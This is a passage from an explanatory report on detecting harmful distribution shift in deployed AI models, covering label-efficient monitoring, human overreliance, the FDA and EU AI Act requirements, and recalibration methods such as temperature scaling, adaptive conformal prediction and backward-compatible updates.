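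A monitor can also combine a few true labels with many that another model supplies. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate, in the simplest version, as

error by machine labels on unlabelled cases + (true error − error by machine labels) on labelled cases

Suppose the error rate calculated from machine labels is 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the machine labels give a rate of 9%, but the true rate is 12%. Adding that difference to the first figure gives an estimate of 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. With this correction, bad machine labels make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

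In one of their tests, the researchers monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions after step 200. Each step included one question with a true label and 15 without. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the machine labels, the alarm came at about step 450. The combined monitor was modestly faster, but the delays were long even though the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In a similar test on images, a monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm.

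### Labels that arrive late or mislead

Nobody can score a prediction of death within two weeks until the two weeks have passed. If a department handles 50 cases a day and labels take 30 days to arrive, it makes 1,500 decisions after a shift before it gets the first label for any of them. A sequential test still works with late labels, but it raises the alarm later.

Hospitals can get labels faster by using software to extract diagnoses from doctors' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect this software too. If doctors start to describe some patients differently, the software may produce wrong labels just when the hospital needs them to check the model.

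Labels are even more misleading when they record decisions that the AI influenced. Suppose a hospital treats the doctor's final diagnosis as the correct answer. In the worked example, doctors follow 95% of the AI's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. On unfamiliar cases, they therefore agree with the AI 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 79% of the time, so the AI appears to be 79% accurate when it is 55% accurate. On familiar cases, it appears to be about 92% accurate. The 35-point drop in accuracy therefore looks like a 12-point drop, and it would look smaller still if the doctors trusted the AI more.

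Treatment can distort labels in the other direction. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

The most direct remedy is for experts to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Later evidence, such as a biopsy, is better still, but doctors order more biopsies for patients the AI has flagged, so a hospital that counts only patients with a biopsy will miss many of the cases the AI wrongly cleared.

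### Monitoring the team

The monitors in all these studies track only the model. But the team can get worse while the model stays the same, for example if doctors gradually stop checking its advice. If the doctors in the worked example came to follow 98% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice, the AI's accuracy would not change.

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
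| Agreement with the AI, before | 91.5% | 79.3% | 90.3% |
| Agreement with the AI, after | 96.2% | 89.9% | 95.6% |
| Joint accuracy, before | 89.5% | 70.3% | 87.6% |
| Joint accuracy, after | 90.2% | 62.9% | 87.5% |

Joint accuracy falls by more than 7 points on unfamiliar cases but rises slightly on familiar ones, so overall accuracy barely changes. Only a breakdown by type of case reveals the loss. *TRIAGE* warns that a model's stable average can likewise hide drift among vulnerable groups of patients.

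The doctors' override rate, or how often they reject the AI's advice, falls from 9.7% to 4.4%. A hospital can see this within days and without labels, but it can't tell why from the rate alone, because the rate would also fall if the AI had improved. A rise is just as ambiguous, since either the AI or the doctors may have become less accurate. But a clear change in either direction is a good reason to label some recent cases.

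The system can also record each doctor's answer before showing the AI's advice, to separate overreliance from the doctors' own mistakes. This first answer is a better label than the final decision because the AI's advice on that case has not influenced it. Asking for two answers takes time, so a hospital might do it for only a random sample of cases.

An alarm also needs a planned response. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that sets out the immediate action for each alarm, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. The immediate action matters most to a doctor using the AI that day, and it could be as simple as hiding the AI's answers for images from one scanner.

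### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most AI that reads medical images as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as some malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules depend on someone connecting a particular injury with the device. If a model's accuracy slips from 90% to 85%, each extra mistake may look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

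The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) encourages manufacturers to plan for monitoring a device's performance after release, but FDA guidance is not binding. Some software that only supports a clinician's judgement falls outside the legal definition of a device.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Where they control the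 input data, they must also make sure the data suit the system's purpose, which comes close to a duty to watch for unfamiliar inputs.

The Act does not prescribe a particular drift test, sample size or acceptable loss of accuracy, so monitoring depends largely on the provider's instructions. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

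## Can confidence and reliance be recalibrated after a shift?

When monitoring shows that a model has become less accurate, its developer can retrain it, but that takes time and many new labelled cases. It is quicker to correct only its confidence scores and leave its answers unchanged. The people who use the model may also learn to correct for its errors.

### One temperature for every case

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. On a task with two answers, a logit of 3 gives 95% confidence. With a temperature of 2, the logit becomes 1.5 and confidence falls to 82%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended this as the simplest and fastest way to correct a neural network's confidence, and often the most effective.

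Developers choose the temperature T by minimising the average cross-entropy against the correct answers in a calibration set. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that there is one best value as long as the model gets at least one calibration case wrong. If it gets them all right, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every answer. This could easily happen to a hospital that refits T on a handful of new cases, because a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. Mattei and Loureiro mention one safeguard, which is to forbid any correction that raises the model's confidence.

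Dividing all the logits by a temperature T never changes which answer comes first, so accuracy stays the same. With two possible answers, it also keeps the cases in the same order of confidence. Suppose a familiar case has a logit of 3 and an unfamiliar one has a logit of 4. With T = 2, confidence falls from 95% to 82% on the familiar case and from 98% to 88% on the unfamiliar one, so a system that defers its least confident cases would still defer the familiar one first. With three or more answers, scaling can change the order of some cases, but T is the same for all of them and doesn't indicate which are unfamiliar.

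A temperature that suits familiar data may also be wrong after a shift. Suppose that, among cases with a logit of 3, the model is right on 82% of familiar ones and 60% of unfamiliar ones. A temperature of 2 is correct for the familiar cases but leaves confidence 22 points too high on the unfamiliar ones, which need a temperature of about 7.4. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, refitting on the mixture gives a temperature of about 2.2 and a confidence of 80% for both kinds. This is right on average but still 20 points too high on unfamiliar cases, so it hardly helps a person judging one.

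*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) proposes adjusting the correction to the size of the shift. The developer corrupts familiar data in known ways and compares the model's outputs on these data with its outputs on the new data. The paper reports good results on kinds of corruption other than those used for the comparison. But the method depends on the outputs changing as the inputs get worse, and the satellite-image encoders' outputs changed too little when the images were cloudy. Some shifts, such as from chest X-rays to knee X-rays, are also not corruptions of familiar data.

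### Giving old cases new weights

Under covariate shift, a developer can reuse old labelled cases by giving more weight to those that have become more common. The weight is the density ratio:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose a calibration set contains 900 older defendants and 100 under 25, and a model is wrong on 10% of the older group and 45% of the younger one. Its error rate on the whole set is 13.5%. The model is then used in a court where half the defendants are under 25. Reweighting the calibration set to match that court gives each older defendant a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error rate is 27.5%, which is correct for the new court, and calculating it requires no labeled cases from there.

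Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that Tibshirani and colleagues used the same weights to restore the coverage of prediction sets. This method works only if the relation between input and correct answer stays the same and the developer knows the density ratio or can estimate it very accurately. The first condition does not hold at the hospital whose new X-ray machine prints a misleading letter on every image, because the letter no longer predicts the disease as it did before.

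Large weights also make the result less reliable. A standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative as the weighted set. In the example, the 1,000 defendants are as informative as about 360 equally weighted ones. If only ten of them had been under 25, each of those ten would need a weight of 50, and the whole set would be as informative as about 40.

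If the old data contain no defendants under 25, as in the training data that Liu and colleagues used, p_old(x) is zero for that group. The ratio is then undefined, and there are no cases to reweight. Reweighting therefore works when familiar kinds of case become more or less common, but not when a kind of case is entirely new.

### Adjusting prediction sets as answers arrive

Gibbs and Candès take a different approach that requires neither condition. They start with an ordinary conformal method, which lists the plausible answers to each case, and change its error setting after every case:

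αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the share of lists allowed to miss the correct answer, αₜ is the setting used for case t, and γ controls the size of each step. The value errₜ is 1 if the list missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.018, which makes the next lists longer, and a hit raises it by 0.002, which makes them slightly shorter. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, so the setting is stable when one list in ten misses.

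If a shift causes 30% of lists to miss, αₜ falls by an average of 0.004 per case, from 0.10 to about 0.06 within ten cases. A larger γ would speed this up but also make the lists vary more in length from one case to the next.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after n cases, whatever the data do,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (nγ)

With the values above and a starting setting of 0.10, the right-hand side is 46/n. After 1,000 cases, the lists' miss rate must be between 5.4% and 14.6%. After 100 cases, the bound is 46 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee.

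They tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would swing each day, with a target coverage of 90%. The fixed method failed badly for some companies, including the mortgage-finance company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year periods differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain. They highlight four stocks for which the fixed method clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

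*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the whole stream of cases. As with ordinary prediction sets, most of the misses could fall on unfamiliar patients, so a doctor can't conclude that the list for her current patient has a 90% chance of being right.

The proof also relies on the list including all of the model's labels whenever αₜ falls below zero, which ensures that the list contains the correct answer. The guarantee no longer holds if the correct answer is not among those labels, as when a model for chest X-rays receives a knee X-ray.

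The method also needs the correct answer after each case. Stock traders get it the next day, but a hospital may learn it only for the cases that someone checks. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to this situation. A language model answers questions, a program estimates the chance that each answer needs correcting, and a reviewer checks the answers whose estimated chance is above a threshold. The threshold moves after each batch to limit the share of reviews that find nothing to correct.

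In one test, the questions shifted from science and engineering towards law, and in another, from well-known subjects to obscure ones. The share of unnecessary reviews stayed fairly steady even when the researchers replaced the estimates with random numbers, but more of the unreviewed answers were then wrong. Adjusting a threshold can't correct a poor ranking of cases. Temperature scaling can't either, and this is its main weakness.

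### Lists that a person and an AI build together

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) include the person in the calibration. The person first lists the answers they consider plausible, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The method uses two thresholds, one for answers the person listed and one for answers they left out.

Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and fluid as possible diagnoses. The AI keeps a listed diagnosis if it considers that diagnosis at least 2% likely, and adds an unlisted one if it considers it at least 30% likely. If the AI gives pneumonia a probability of 55%, a collapsed lung 40% and fluid 1%, the final list is pneumonia and collapsed lung.

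The designer sets two targets. The AI should rarely remove the correct answer from the person's list, and if the answer is missing, the AI should add it at a chosen rate. After each case, the online version adjusts only the threshold that applied to the correct answer, using the same kind of update as Gibbs and Candès.

The main test used recorded human labels for 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, with different amounts of visual noise. At the highest noise level, the two labels people chose most often included the correct one 80% of the time. The joint lists included it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 labels. Lists from the AI alone averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The published figures are consistent with a method that kept 95% of the correct labels people had listed and recovered 70% of those they had missed, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

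Noorani and colleagues then tested the online version under two shifts. In one, the photographs went from very noisy to less noisy. In the other, the human lists grew from two labels to three, to imitate people who change their strategy as they get used to an AI. The online version stayed close to both targets. With fixed thresholds, set on even clearer photographs or on one-label lists, the results drifted away from the targets and did not recover.

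No live person took part in these tests. The study simulated a change of strategy by taking the three most common recorded labels instead of two, which is much more regular than how a tired or annoyed doctor might change. In a medical test with synthetic patients, a rule-based system produced the "human" lists. The study also did not check whether people choose the right answer from the final list.

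The two targets also converge at different speeds. Guaranteeing that the AI will catch what a doctor misses takes longer when the doctor is better, because only her misses provide cases for adjusting the threshold for additions. If her list misses the correct diagnosis for 4% of patients, 1,000 patients provide just 40 such cases. With a step size of 0.05, the guarantee would still allow an error of about 50 percentage points.

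### Learning to discount an AI's confidence

People may also be able to mentally adjust for an AI's miscalibrated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

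The AI was right half the time in every group. In the overconfident group, its stated confidence was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. In the reversed group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
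| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident AI learned to accept fewer of its wrong answers, from 62% at first to 19% by the end, without rejecting more of its correct answers.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula close to temperature scaling. The log-odds a person assigns to the AI being right equal b plus w times the log-odds the AI reports. The weight w corresponds to 1/T, where T is the temperature, and b is the person's general trust in the AI. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. When the AI reported 50% confidence, an average participant would at first have believed it was 65% likely to be right, and by the end 13% likely.

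Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each other group. Their estimated w was about zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not learned to reverse it.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect judge could have scored 97%. On unfamiliar cases, confidence may carry little information. Participants also got feedback within seconds. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, a doctor would need 500 cases to see 50 unfamiliar ones, and she would have to recognise them to learn a separate rule for them. The AI's calibration never changed during the experiment, so the results don't show how quickly people would unlearn a rule that had stopped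 working.

### Teaching people about the AI's mistakes

An organisation can train people instead of waiting for them to learn from experience. Chiang and Yin (2022) tried machine-learning literacy tutorials, and He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried an exercise in which people debug the AI's advice.

The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's advice and highlighted words that explained it. They judged ten reviews before an exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight of each ten. In the exercise, participants corrected the highlighting on eight more reviews, said whether the advice was right, and got feedback. The AI was wrong on four of these reviews. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

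Among people who did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also got no better at resisting wrong advice, keeping a correct first answer 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% before.

The exercise seems to have made people warier but not more discerning, as the general caution did in the earlier worked example. They may not have needed a warning. Before the exercise, participants across all groups thought the AI had been right on about 5.8 of the ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. A lesson with as many wrong answers as right ones was unlikely to correct that underestimate.

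The study measured the drop in accuracy against people's own earlier scores, not against the control group, so tiredness may explain some of it, as sessions averaged 51 minutes. The AI's accuracy was the same before and after, so the study does not show whether the exercise would have helped if the AI had become worse. Some extra suspicion might have been useful then.

### When an update undoes what users have learned

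Retraining a model can fix its errors after a shift and still make the team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

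Suppose the old model made 50 errors per 1,000 patients, all on younger people, and the doctor caught 40 of them because she knew to check. That left ten wrong decisions. The new model makes only 20 errors per 1,000, but they are all on elderly patients, and she accepts every one. The team now makes twice as many wrong decisions, even though the model is more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects for defects. Workers could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time and always failed on the same kind of object, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to trust it. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%.

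If the improved AI failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, the workers' scores rose. If it failed on new kinds of objects, they scored lower than workers whose AI had not improved, because they had to relearn when it failed. A worker who accepted every answer would have broken even before the update and earned a cent per round after it, so the loss came from relying on an outdated idea of when the AI was wrong.

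Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. They trained old models on 200 records and new ones on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The new models ranked cases better every time, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Models trained on 200 records are unusually crude, so updates to a mature product would probably cause less disruption.

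A developer can make an update more compatible by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = L + λ · [old model was right] · L

Here L is the ordinary loss on a case, and λ sets the extra penalty for a new mistake. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. After a concept shift, developers should base the penalty on newly labelled cases, because otherwise it would preserve answers that are no longer correct. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) tailored the training loss to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some people.

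Even temperature scaling, which changes a model's confidence but none of its answers, can lead users to misjudge the model. By the end of Li and Steyvers' experiment, people with the overconfident AI thought it was probably right only when it reported at least roughly 66% confidence. If its developer then corrected its confidence to match the standard group's AI, those people would reject roughly a quarter of its correct answers until they adjusted. This is an estimate from the group's average behaviour, and the experiment did not include such a switch. It suggests that a hospital should tell its doctors when it recalibrates a model, and give them practice cases with known answers so they can relearn what the model's confidence means.
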